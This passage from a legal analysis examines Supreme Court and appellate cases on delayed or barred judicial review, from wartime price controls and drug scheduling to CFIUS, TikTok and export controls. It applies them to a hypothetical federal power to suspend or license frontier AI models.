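The Supreme Court has come closest to deciding whether a valid delegation needs judicial review in two criminal cases, one about wartime beef prices and one about an illegal drug. In each, Congress had made it a crime to disobey an official's order and had restricted challenges to the order. The defendants lost both times, but the Court relied on the fact that some court could still review the official's actions.

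### Sixty days to protest

The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 let a Price Administrator set maximum prices that "in his judgment" were "generally fair and equitable" and would help prevent wartime inflation. On 10 December 1942 he capped wholesale beef prices. A jury later found that Albert Yakus, president of a Boston packing company, and several other wholesalers had knowingly broken the cap within eight days.

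At trial the wholesalers offered to prove that the cap would force even an efficient business to sell at a loss. The judge excluded this evidence as irrelevant, because Congress had created a separate procedure for such complaints:

1. A seller had 60 days from the start of a price regulation to send the Administrator a protest with written evidence. After that, the seller could protest only on grounds that had arisen later.
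2. The Administrator had to respond within 30 days of the protest or 90 days of the regulation, whichever was later. He could grant or deny the protest, hold a hearing or allow more evidence.
3. A seller who lost had 30 days to go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a new court staffed by existing federal judges. It could set aside a price that was unlawful or arbitrary, but it could not suspend one while it decided.
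4. The losing side then had 30 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If it did ask, the price stayed in force until the Supreme Court had finished.

The act denied every other court "jurisdiction or power to consider the validity" of a price regulation, though trial judges could still decide whether the act itself was constitutional. Yakus never protested. The 60 days for doing so ran out in early February 1943, and a grand jury indicted him on 24 February, according to Greve (2019).

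### One court was enough

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions 6–3 in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Chief Justice Stone wrote that a delegation is invalid only if its standards give so little guidance that nobody could tell "in a proper proceeding" whether the official had obeyed Congress. The act provided such a proceeding, so he did not have to consider a statute without one.

The wholesalers also argued that the procedure denied them due process. Stone replied that they could have tested the price without breaking the law, and that the act forced nobody to sell beef. Congress had reason to fear that litigation in 85 district courts and eleven appeals courts would leave prices uneven across the country, and that inflation would do damage before the cases ended. Judges often refuse to suspend a measure when delay would hurt the public, so Congress could make that choice for them.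 He added that governments may sometimes act first and answer in court afterwards, as when health officials destroy food without a hearing.

As for the criminal trial, Stone pointed out that defendants routinely lose constitutional arguments by raising them too late. For more than fifty years, shippers and railways had faced prosecution for departing from official freight rates that they could challenge only before a separate commission. He left open the cases of a regulation that was unconstitutional on its face and of a seller convicted while still diligently pursuing a protest.

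Justice Rutledge, joined by Justice Murphy, agreed that the delegation was valid, that Congress could channel challenges into one court, and that it could forbid judges to suspend prices in the meantime. But he thought Congress could not have a court try a criminal case and also forbid the judge to consider whether the rule behind the charge was lawful. He imagined a regulation that set a lower maximum price for merchants of one race or religion than for others. If missing the deadline to challenge the regulation forfeited every objection, a court would have to convict a merchant from that group for charging what his competitors were allowed to charge.

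Rutledge also objected to splitting a criminal trial in two, with the jury deciding whether the defendant had broken the rule and a distant civil court deciding, mostly from written evidence, whether the rule was valid. He thought the split was unnecessary because judges could already order sellers to comply and punish them for contempt if they didn't.

Justice Roberts dissented on broader grounds. He thought the act's aims were so vague that no judge could show that a price failed to serve them, which made review "a solemn farce". Of the 31 Emergency Court decisions he found, 28 dismissed the complaint and three sent the matter back to the Administrator. That record fits his theory, but we would expect a similar record if most of the prices had been lawful.

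A government lawyer could use much of Stone's reasoning to defend a single, fast route for challenges to AI orders, because a dangerous model might also do harm while a case was pending. But the war mattered to Stone's opinion, and the order to the wholesalers was milder than a suspension, since they could keep trading at the capped price if they could bear the loss. The price act also gave licences more protection. Rutledge noted in a footnote that a seller's licence could be suspended only through a case in an ordinary state or federal court, and for at most twelve months.

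### A temporary ban on "Euphoria"

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts dangerous drugs into five schedules, and schedule I carries the heaviest penalties. To add a drug permanently, the Attorney General must get a scientific evaluation from the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who can veto the listing. The Attorney General must also weigh eight factors, notify the public and give it a hearing. Anyone the listing harms can challenge it in a federal appeals court. The listing process usually took six to twelve months. Drug makers used that time to sell "designer drugs", which had effects similar to those of banned drugs but slightly different chemistry.

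In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to schedule I when that was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". He had to publish 30 days' notice and consider any comments from the health secretary, whose usual veto did not apply. He had to weigh only three of the usual eight factors, all about abuse and public health. The drug still had to meet the ordinary tests for schedule I, such as a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The order lasted a year, or 18 months if he had begun the permanent process. Congress also provided that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review".

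The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), to which the Attorney General had passed this power, temporarily banned a stimulant known as Euphoria in 1987. While the ban was in force, agents found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted them, and the judge sentenced Daniel to 42 months in prison and Lyrissa to 27, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Touby*.

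The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard" was an intelligible principle. But they argued that such a principle is meant to let courts check whether the official followed it, and that Congress had defeated this purpose by barring review. At the Supreme Court argument, their lawyer called the result "unchecked power". The government's lawyer replied that the bar lasted only until an indictment.

In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the justices unanimously accepted the government's reading. Justice O'Connor reasoned that the bar only postponed a lawsuit for up to 18 months, because another section allowed judicial review of a permanent listing. She also held that the bar did not stop a defendant from challenging the temporary order as a defence to prosecution. Such a challenge was "sufficient" for a court to check whether the Attorney General had obeyed Congress, and "under these circumstances"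 the nondelegation doctrine did not require a chance to sue beforehand.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, agreed but called defendants' ability to challenge the order at trial "essential to the result". Congress had barred direct challenges to a temporary order but had not mentioned criminal trials, so he applied the presumption in favour of review. He wrote that judicial review "perfects" a delegation, in a passage the Eighth Circuit later quoted in the South Dakota land case. Because criminal law restricts liberty so severely, he thought defendants' ability to make this challenge was a "constitutional necessity". He did not extend that conclusion to standards enforced without criminal penalties.

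*Yakus* and *Touby* therefore allow Congress to delay judicial review and confine it to one court. Neither case decided whether Congress may remove review altogether, although the Ninth Circuit upheld a broader bar in an export case, *United States v. Bozarov* (1992). *Touby* also leaves some doubt about how much review is enough. O'Connor wrote "sufficient" directly after discussing the defence at trial, so that defence might be enough by itself, but she did not say the same of postponed review.

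The delay has since grown. Temporary drug orders now last two years (DEA, 2017), and the Attorney General can extend them for a third year (Drug Policy Facts). The Supreme Court has not considered whether the longer wait matters. Defendants use the defence that *Touby* preserved. For example, in an appeal over ethylone, one man argued that the DEA had not followed the statute when it temporarily banned the drug (appendix filed with the Supreme Court, 2018).

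### Missing the deadline in later cases

The Court has not overruled *Yakus*, but it has been reluctant to extend it. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), a clean-air law barred defendants from contesting an "emission standard" that they could have challenged earlier in the D.C. Circuit. The Court still let a demolition contractor argue that a rule about handling asbestos was not an emission standard. Justice Powell, concurring, suggested that *Yakus* might rest on Congress's war powers. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which Marshall cited in *Touby*, the Court held that the government, in prosecuting two men for returning after deportation, could not treat a deportation order as conclusive if flaws in the original hearing had deprived them of any judicial review of it.

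Two later cases were civil suits over junk faxes. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of most FCC orders and sets a 60-day deadline for challenges, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?* (2025). In *PDR Network v. Carlton & Harris Chiropractic* (2019), a medical practice sued the publisher of a drug reference book for faxing it an offer of a free e-book. The FCC had long treated such offers as advertisements, and the appeals court held that the trial judge had to accept that reading.

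The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether that was right. According to SCOTUSblog, one issue for the lower court was whether the publisher had a "prior" and "adequate" opportunity to seek review. Section 703 of the APA lets people contest agency action when the government or a private party tries to enforce it, unless they had a prior, adequate and exclusive opportunity to do so. Courthouse News reported that Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned whether Congress could make judges treat agency orders as controlling law regardless of what the statute said. Rutledge had objected to much the same thing in 1944.

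In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a Hobbs Act case, six justices held that a trial judge in a civil enforcement case must decide what the statute being enforced means and owes the agency's interpretation only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's summary.

If Congress copied the Hobbs Act's wording into an AI statute, a developer that missed the deadline could probably still argue, in a civil suit over penalties, that its protein-design system was not a "general-purpose" model. A claim that the agency ignored test results would be less sure to survive, because *McLaughlin* concerned a statute's meaning, not the quality of an agency's reasoning. Congress could try to block both arguments by adding the price act's explicit ban on any other court considering an order's validity. A developer facing criminal charges would then have to ask the Supreme Court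 to limit *Yakus* to wartime.

### A model suspended in 2027

Suppose Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power, like those in some bills now before it, to suspend a frontier model for a year when that was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". She could extend the suspension by six months if she had begun proceedings for a permanent ban, and wilfully violating the suspension would be a crime. She gives notice on 1 March 2027, and the suspension starts on 31 March.

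The table compares a statute modeled on the 1984 drug law with one that also borrows the price act's protest procedure and its bar on review by other courts. The table covers claims that the Secretary broke the statute.

| Date | Drug-law version | Price-act version |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | No court will hear the developer yet | The developer may protest to the Secretary |
| 30 May 2027 | No change | Last day to protest |
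| 29 June 2027 | No change | Last day for her first response to a protest made on 30 May |
| 29 July 2027 | No change | If she denied the protest on 29 June, last day to go to the special court |
| 31 March 2028 | Suspension ends unless she has begun permanent proceedings | Same |
| 30 September 2028 | Last day of an extended suspension; the developer can challenge any permanent ban in an appeals court | Same, but the special court may already have ruled |
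| Whenever prosecutors bring charges | The judge must consider whether the suspension was lawful | The judge may not consider it, apart from the situations *Yakus* left open |

The retaliation complaint could move faster under the drug-law version. It is a constitutional claim, and the words "not subject to judicial review" are probably not clear enough to bar such claims, so the developer could sue in April 2027. Under the price-act version, the developer would probably have to take that claim to the special court as well.

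The defence at trial would be less useful to an AI company than it was to the Toubys. If the developer restarted its service on 1 June 2027 and a grand jury indicted it in September, a judge could then examine the Secretary's findings, a year before any permanent ban had to exist. But most developers would obey the suspension, because their executives would otherwise risk prison on their lawyers' reading of the statute, and cloud providers and business customers would probably refuse to deal with a suspended model.

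Under the drug-law version, a developer that obeys a suspension can go to court only if the Secretary issues a permanent ban. If she lets the suspension lapse on 30 September 2028 without issuing one, no court will have reviewed whether she complied with the statute, and the model will probably be obsolete. She could then suspend its successor in the same way. In her reasoning about postponement, O'Connor assumed that the process would end in an order someone could challenge. A developer facing a second suspension could fairly argue that Congress had removed review for every company that obeys the law. A careful company might therefore prefer the price-act version, despite its short deadlines, because it offers a hearing in 2027 without anyone having to commit a crime.

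## National security decisions placed beyond review: air routes, CIA dismissals and foreign takeovers

Albert Yakus and the Toubys could each have had a judge examine the order they broke, but some national security decisions never get that check. Courts have refused most challenges to the President's choice of airlines for overseas routes, the CIA's dismissal of employees, and presidential orders against foreign takeovers. Of these three, Congress expressly barred judicial review only for the takeover orders.

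### An air route to the Caribbean

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required airlines to get a certificate for their routes from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board decided by itself which airlines could fly between states, and an airline could challenge its decision in court. For routes abroad or to American possessions, the Board had to send its decision to the President, who could approve, reject or rewrite it before anyone else saw it.

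Waterman Steamship Corporation and Chicago and Southern Air Lines both applied to fly between the mainland and the Caribbean. The President told the Board to change its draft, and the final order gave a certificate to Chicago and Southern and refused one to Waterman. The only published reason for the changes was "certain factors relating to our broad national welfare" and other matters for which the President had special responsibility.

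Waterman sued, claiming that the Board lacked substantial evidence that its rival was fit to run the route and had refused to reopen the case when the rival's circumstances changed. The act let courts review "any order, affirmative or negative", except orders about foreign airlines that needed the President's approval. Waterman was an American company, so on a literal reading it could sue.

In *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman S.S. Corp* (1948), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that courts could not review the award of an overseas air route, either before or after the President approved it. Justice Jackson accepted that the statute, read literally, allowed review, but thought Congress could not have meant that. He wrote that judges could not review the President's part of the order because it might rest on secret intelligence and because foreign policy calls for decisions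 that courts have "neither aptitude, facilities nor responsibility" to make. The Civil Aeronautics Board's part was only a recommendation until the President approved it. If a court reviewed the recommendation first and the President could then ignore the judgment, the judges would merely be giving him legal advice, which federal courts do not do.

Justice Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the Board's work could easily be separated from the President's. Courts could check whether the Board had followed the act without reviewing the President's foreign policy, since his approval "cannot make valid invalid orders of the Board". He pointed out that the ruling also covered flights from Seattle to Juneau and between two points in Hawaii; Alaska and Hawaii were then US territories. He warned that in a later case the Board might deny an airline a fair hearing and no court could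 correct it.

Douglas had the better reading of the statute, and Congress eventually moved towards it. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let the President disapprove a foreign route decision only for reasons of foreign relations or national defence, not to favour another carrier. Any decision he did not disapprove took effect as the Board's own, and courts could review it. The Department of Transportation now makes these decisions under much the same rules. Courts had already found one exception to *Waterman*. In 1967 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reviewed a claim that the Board had no power to authorise certain package-tour charters abroad. The Supreme Court divided evenly on the case a year later, which left the ruling in place without making it a national precedent.

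The Supreme Court has never overruled *Waterman*, and a government lawyer could cite it to argue that courts cannot review a decision on an AI licence that needed the President's signature. But Justice Jackson relied on the fact that the air routes were foreign. He described the Board's power over domestic routes as conventional regulation, and a licence to sell a model to Americans looks more like permission to fly a domestic route. He also assumed that judges could not examine secret evidence in private, which they now do regularly, including in challenges to terrorist designations.

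### Giving the decision to the President

A court today could dismiss Waterman's challenge more simply, because *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) held that the APA does not cover the President's actions. In that case, the Commerce Department had counted federal employees stationed overseas, most of them in the military, in their home states for the 1990 census. Massachusetts lost a House seat to Washington State as a result and sued under the APA.

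By law the Secretary of Commerce reports the census totals to the President, who then tells Congress how many seats each state gets. Five justices held that the Secretary's report was not a final agency action, since it had no direct effect until the President acted and he could still order changes. Massachusetts could not use the APA against the President either. The act's definition of an agency neither includes nor excludes him, and out of respect for his constitutional position the Court would not apply the act to him unless Congress expressly said so. The Court did consider the state's constitutional claim, but rejected it.

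*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) concerned the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. An independent commission had recommended a list of military bases to close, and the President could accept or reject only the whole list. Senator Arlen Specter, shipyard workers and others alleged that the Defense Department and the commission had violated procedures set by Congress. All nine justices agreed that the suit failed. Chief Justice Rehnquist treated the commission's list as a recommendation, like the census report.

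The challengers had also argued that a President who accepts an unlawful list exceeds his statutory power and therefore violates the Constitution. Rehnquist rejected this argument because it would turn every claim that an official broke a statute into a constitutional claim. So if a law barred review of everything except constitutional claims, the developer could not revive its complaint about the protein-design system by arguing that a misreading of "general-purpose" violates the separation of powers.

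If Congress gave the licensing decision to the President, the complaint about ignored test results could no longer be brought, because it depends on the APA. The protein-design complaint might survive in a suit outside the APA. *Dalton* assumed, without deciding, that courts can sometimes hear a claim that the President broke a statute, and the 2026 tariff ruling rejected a President's reading of his powers. But *Dalton* also held that courts cannot review how a President uses a power that Congress has left to his discretion.

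Licensing decisions would get this protection only if Congress made the President decide personally. Donohue explains that lower courts apply *Franklin* only where the President has final responsibility for the last step that directly affects the parties. If the Secretary signed the refusal and the President had only announced a policy, the developer could still sue her under the APA. It might not even need the APA, because in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) the D.C. Circuit let businesses sue the Secretary of Labor over a presidential order penalising federal contractors that permanently replaced strikers, and it struck the order down. A President could plausibly decide on a handful of frontier models a year, but probably not on every update to them.

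### An electronics technician at the CIA

Congress can also make an official's decisions nearly unreviewable by the way it words the official's power. A man known in court as John Doe joined the CIA in 1973 as a clerk-typist and became a covert electronics technician. In January 1982 he told a security officer that he was gay. He denied disclosing classified information to any partner, and a polygraph examiner told him he had answered every question truthfully. The CIA's security office still called his homosexuality a threat, declined to explain why, and recommended his dismissal.

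The Director dismissed Doe under the National Security Act of 1947, which let him dismiss an employee if he should "deem such termination necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". The act contained no clause about judicial review. In the Supreme Court's *Webster, Director of Central Intelligence v. Doe* (1988), Chief Justice Rehnquist put most weight on the word "deem", which made the power depend on what the Director thought rather than on whether the dismissal was in fact necessary. A judge could test the Director's view only by cross-examining him about the nation's security. All eight justices who took part agreed that Congress had committed the decision to agency discretion, so Doe could not use the APA to argue that it was arbitrary.

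The hypothetical AI statute applies whenever the Secretary "determines" that the national interest requires a refusal, a standard that also depends on her own opinion. The complaint about test results would therefore be at risk even without a review bar. But she could not rely on *Webster* alone. Rehnquist also looked at the rest of the 1947 act, which made the Director responsible for protecting intelligence sources and therefore dependent on trustworthy staff. A software company is not in such a position of trust. Any definition of a frontier model would also give a judge some law to apply to the protein-design complaint.

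The Court allowed Doe's constitutional claims to proceed, by six votes to two, because Congress had not clearly barred them. Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that a decision could not be the Director's alone and still be open to a constitutional challenge. He denied that every constitutional violation must have a remedy in court, and noted that Congress need not have created the lower federal courts. Justice O'Connor would also have barred the claims, but on the narrower ground that the CIA's work is central to the President's own power over foreign relations.

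Scalia also objected that if the CIA denied dismissing Doe for being gay, a judge could not settle the matter without learning the Director's other possible reasons, which might include Doe's failures on secret missions. Rehnquist replied that trial judges could limit the evidence each side had to hand over, and that courts already heard employment discrimination suits against the CIA.

Scalia was right that a court hearing a claim about motive ends up examining the rest of the decision. To decide the developer's retaliation claim, the judge would have to ask whether the Secretary would have refused the licence even if the chief executive had kept quiet, which means looking at the evidence about the model. The developer could then get the court to look at some test results that it could not raise directly. Even if the developer won, it might not be able to sell the model. The Supreme Court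 noted that judges weigh the public interest before ordering relief such as reinstatement, and a judge might only tell the Secretary to decide again without regard to the criticism. Doe's case never reached the question of relief, because the D.C. Circuit rejected his remaining constitutional claims in 1993.

### Security clearances

Four months before *Webster*, the Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal convictions and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

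The Court held by five votes to three that the Board could not examine the reasons for refusing the clearance. It could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, and whether Egan could have moved to another post. Congress had not barred review here either. Justice Blackmun relied on the President's own authority over national security information, which he said "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". He added that courts are reluctant to intrude on military and security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

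Egan raised no constitutional claim, so the D.C. Circuit has had to work out how the case applies to people who do. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), it allowed a constitutional challenge to the questions the Defense Department asked clearance holders, because the challenge did not concern any individual decision. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), it held that an FBI employee could sue over colleagues' knowingly false reports of security concerns about him, made for discriminatory reasons, but could not contest the decision to investigate him. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), however, it treated some of an FBI employee's constitutional challenges to losing his clearance as political questions. That is hard to reconcile with the spirit of *Webster*, which let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims in court.

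The clearance cases are thus more favourable to the government than *Webster*, so its lawyers would have reason to describe a frontier licence as a decision about who may hold dangerous secrets. The comparison is weak because Blackmun was writing about information that belongs to the government, whereas a developer creates its own model with its own money. It would be stronger if the developer had trained the model on classified data, or if the government also cut off the staff's access to classified projects when it refused the licence. Even then, losing a clearance would not by itself stop the company from selling a model to the public.

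### Four wind farms in Oregon

The statute on foreign takeovers is the closest of these to the hypothetical AI law, because it sets a broad security standard and explicitly bars judicial review. The President may suspend or prohibit a deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. He must find that there is "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might threaten national security, and that other laws do not give him adequate power to deal with the threat. His actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review". The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the Treasury Secretary, investigates deals for him.

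In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. The sites lay in or near restricted airspace where the Navy trained. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the land, and in September President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to sell. Ralls had answered questions and made a presentation to officials, but nobody had told it what the threat was or shown it any evidence. The government later conceded Ralls's claim that other foreign-owned turbines were operating in the area.

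Ralls sued, and the trial judge held that the bar on judicial review covered two of its claims, that the President had exceeded his powers under the statute and that he had denied Ralls equal protection. According to the law firm Hunton's *Federal Court Affirms Broad Largely Unreviewable Presidential Powers to Force Divestment*, she accepted that courts can generally decide the limits of a power Congress grants, even in national security, but found clear enough evidence that Congress had ruled out such review here. Ralls did not appeal either point, so the appeals court never decided whether the bar covers a constitutional claim about the President's reasons, which is the kind of claim the developer would make about retaliation.

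In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously let the company's procedural claim go forward, holding that the bar on review did not cover it. They required "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress meant to exclude constitutional claims. The clause protected the President's action "to suspend or prohibit" a deal, which they read as his final decision and not the steps leading up to it. The government argued that the reports CFIUS must send to Congress showed that Congress meant to do the supervising itself. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant an annual report to replace the courts in enforcing fair procedure.

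The judges also rejected the argument that the case was a political question. Ralls wanted to see the evidence and reply before the President decided, not to have the court rule on whether the wind farms were dangerous. Courts have long experience of deciding what a fair procedure requires.

After *Mullin*, courts may stop drawing this distinction between a decision and the steps before it under other statutes. *Mullin* rejected the distinction for claims that an official broke the immigration statute. It does not overrule *Ralls*, because *Ralls* concerned a constitutional claim and a clause about "actions" and "findings". A lawyer drafting an AI statute to prevent judicial review would still copy the immigration wording and add an express reference to constitutional claims.

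The government next argued that Ralls had no property to protect, because it bought the companies knowing that the President might cancel the deal. The judges answered that Ralls's contracts, permits and rights to use the land had fully vested under Oregon law. They distinguished *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which a company's court-ordered hold on Iranian assets depended on a federal licence that the government could revoke at any time.

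That distinction helps a developer with some of its losses. An AI licence revocable at the Secretary's discretion might count for little as property, as in *Dames & Moore*. But the developer's customer contracts, data-centre leases and the model itself don't come from the licence. If the Secretary withdrew permission a month after release, the developer could claim that she had deprived it of those. A first-time applicant would have a harder case, although an order to stop using the model in its own offices would affect something it already owned.

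Due process required the government to tell Ralls what it planned to do, give it access to the unclassified evidence, and let it rebut that evidence before the President acted. The government could do all of this at the CFIUS stage, so the President did not have to hear from the company himself. It did not have to reveal classified material or the President's thinking. The judges acknowledged that the extra procedure might not change the President's mind.

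The judges also left the president's order in place. They sent the case back so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, and in 2015 the company settled and agreed to sell the wind farms. An AI developer that won a similar ruling would get to see the test results and dispute them. That would help if the Secretary's staff had misread an evaluation, but not if she had relied on intelligence reports that the developer can't see.

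Ralls also revived its claims against the earlier CFIUS order, which had lasted 57 days before the President replaced it. Courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force, but the D.C. Circuit applied an exception for short-lived actions that the same company may well face again. The court presumes that an action lasting less than two years is too short for all appeals to be completed. The review bar covered only the President's actions, so Ralls could pursue its APA claims against the committee. A developer whose 18-month suspension had lapsed could use the same exception if it had another model coming, but only for claims that Congress had left open to review.

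Congress kept the bar on judicial review when it revised the takeover law in 2018, and it required any other challenge under that law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel sued in January 2025, alleging that President Biden had blocked their merger for electoral reasons and had decided the outcome before the review ended. President Trump allowed the deal that June, before the court had ruled, so it is still unsettled whether *Ralls* would let a company prove that a President's security finding was a pretext.

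### TikTok and the government's security judgment

Congress took a different course with TikTok. An act of April 2024 named the app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and sought to force a sale by barring American app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok while ByteDance kept it. The act let the President decide which other apps controlled by a foreign adversary posed a significant threat, after a public notice and a report to Congress. Companies could challenge the act, or any decision under it, but only in the D.C. Circuit and within fixed deadlines.

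The courts ruled quickly on TikTok's challenge to the ban, which it filed in May 2024. TikTok lost in the D.C. Circuit that December and in the Supreme Court on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect. A developer whose model had been suspended would want a ruling that quickly, and Congress could provide for one without barring any claim.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, the middle level of review for laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The Court accepted the justification that China could use the app to collect data on some 170 million American users. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's informed judgment on that point. TikTok also argued that Congress could have forbidden the company to share the data, but the Court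 held that intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive alternative.

The Court deferred considerably to the government's prediction of what China might do, but the government still had to identify the harm, support it with evidence, and show that a sale would address it. The justices relied only on the public record, although the government had filed classified evidence in the lower court. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed that choice because TikTok's lawyers had not been able to see the classified material.

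An AI developer might lose under this test, since a court would probably defer to a well-supported prediction that a model could help someone build a weapon. But in *TikTok* the Court deferred to a decision that Congress had made after years of negotiations between the company and the executive branch. A Secretary who sent a one-paragraph refusal would have given the court no comparable record. And if the developer showed that she was punishing it for its chief executive's criticism, she would lose the benefit of intermediate scrutiny. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court held that a state regulator may not use her power over insurers to suppress an advocacy group's speech, even though she has authority to enforce the insurance laws.

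## Export controls before 2026: the closest precedents

Most exporters have no route to court like the one Congress gave TikTok. If the Commerce Department refuses a company permission to send technology abroad, the company usually cannot have a court review whether the refusal was reasonable. Export controls are the closest existing system to the hypothetical AI statute because they cover software, bind American companies and rely on officials' judgments about national security. Courts have upheld this arrangement for exports while retaining limited review, but they were less comfortable with it when the export was computer code that someone wanted to publish.

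### An exemption from the APA

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep lists of controlled items and of foreign parties that threaten national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports accordingly. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821(a), "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" most of the APA. The excluded parts include section 553, which normally requires an agency to invite public comment before it issues a rule, and sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review. An exporter therefore cannot argue under the APA that a refusal was arbitrary. The two exceptions to the exemption both concern civil penalties, which the Secretary can impose only after a hearing.

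The clause exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) but does not bar all lawsuits. It does not mention constitutional claims or suits outside the APA, so exporters have tried bringing those instead.

The wording comes from the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA), which had a stricter clause for licences. An applicant could appeal a refusal to an administrative law judge within the department, but only to argue that the item was not on the control list. The Secretary then made the final decision, which was "not subject to judicial review" (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2002). From August 1988, people penalised for breaking the rules could appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which could set aside findings that lacked substantial evidence. Cordell, in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, observed that exporters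 could get review of enforcement actions more easily than of other administrative decisions.

The 1979 act was temporary, and it was lapsed for nearly all the years between 1994 and 2018. Presidents continued the controls under IEEPA, the emergency statute in the 2026 tariff case. As the D.C. Circuit (2010) pointed out, IEEPA does not address judicial review, so exporters in those years could argue that the APA applied. ECRA is permanent, so the APA exemption no longer depends on Congress renewing the statute.

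Weapons come under a different law, the Arms Export Control Act, under which the State Department keeps the United States Munitions List. A 1989 amendment bars judicial review of the designation of defence articles "in regulations issued under this section". Read literally, this protects the decision to list a type of item, but not the refusal of a licence to one company. If Congress copied the clause for AI, a developer could not challenge in court a regulation that brought a class of models under control, but the clause alone would not stop it from suing if it were refused a licence.

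### Descramblers and oscilloscopes

Elizabeth Martinez and her fiancé, Mario Valladares, ran a Miami company that exported satellite television descramblers. The munitions list covered descramblers under a heading for cryptographic equipment. The couple knew they needed licences but did not get them, and they used false invoices. After their convictions, they argued only that a television descrambler is not military and did not belong on the list.

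In *United States v. Martinez* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, refused to consider the defendants' argument that satellite TV descramblers did not belong on the US Munitions List, because it regarded the list's contents as a political question. The judges found nearly all the signs of a political question set out in *Baker v. Carr*. Experts disagreed about the descramblers, which the judges took as evidence that no manageable standard existed, and officials might have relied on intelligence reports that no court would see. The judges doubted whether the 1989 amendment barring judicial review of the list's contents applied to a case that had begun earlier, but they cited it as support.

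The point about experts is weak, since courts settle disputes between experts all the time. The State Department's regulations also gave the judges a standard to apply, because they based a listing mainly on whether an item was "inherently military in character". The Supreme Court's later decision in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, the passport case, makes it harder to call the meaning of a legal term a political question. Martinez and Valladares raised no constitutional claim, and the court left open how it would treat an exporter who did.

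The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reached the same result that year under the Commerce Department's statute. Prosecutors accused Arnold and Rona Mandel of shipping computers, oscilloscopes and test equipment worth more than $933,000 to Hong Kong without licences. The department had returned their only application as inadequate, and the indictment alleged that they then presented its number as a licence number. The Mandels asked for the department's records, hoping to show that it had listed the equipment without following the statute, which required the Secretary to consider, for instance, whether foreign buyers could get the same goods elsewhere.

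In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), the Ninth Circuit held that defendants cannot challenge a listing decision at trial. The trial judge had ordered the Commerce Department to hand over its records. When it declined, the judge barred the prosecution from proving that the goods were on the control list, which left it with little case. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Judge Rymer wrote that a court is poorly suited to decide "whether a particular oscilloscope has an impact on war and peace". She and one colleague also called the listing a political question. The third judge thought this unnecessary because an earlier case about the same statutory scheme already settled the matter.

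That earlier case, *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1988), is worse for an AI developer than *Mandel*. The Spawrs had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union and denied that the mirrors fell within a controlled category. The Ninth Circuit held that the trial judge had to accept the Secretary's answer, "[r]ight or wrong". Under that rule, the Secretary decides both which categories to control and which products belong in them. A developer that argued its protein-design system was not a "general-purpose" model would be making the Spawrs' argument, and it could lose even if it was correct.

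*Touby*, the 1991 case about the temporary drug ban, by contrast supports review, because it let defendants challenge a listing at trial. In *Mandel* itself, Judge Rymer distinguished the Supreme Court cases that require some review of an administrative order before it can support a conviction. Those cases concerned a particular person's deportation or draft status, whereas a control list applies to everyone and does not decide any defendant's individual rights. An order suspending one company's model decides that company's rights, so a developer prosecuted for disobeying it would have a better claim to review than the Mandels had.

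### A nondelegation challenge to the review bar

Ognian Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official, raised the issue that the broadcasting, nuclear and drug cases left undecided. In 1981 he negotiated with a Dutch company to buy computer disc manufacturing equipment supplied by an American firm. The equipment was on the control list and left the United States without a licence. A grand jury indicted Bozarov in 1983, but nobody in the US Attorney's office told him. He visited Puerto Rico without trouble in 1990, but federal agents arrested him that December when he arrived in San Francisco with a trade delegation.

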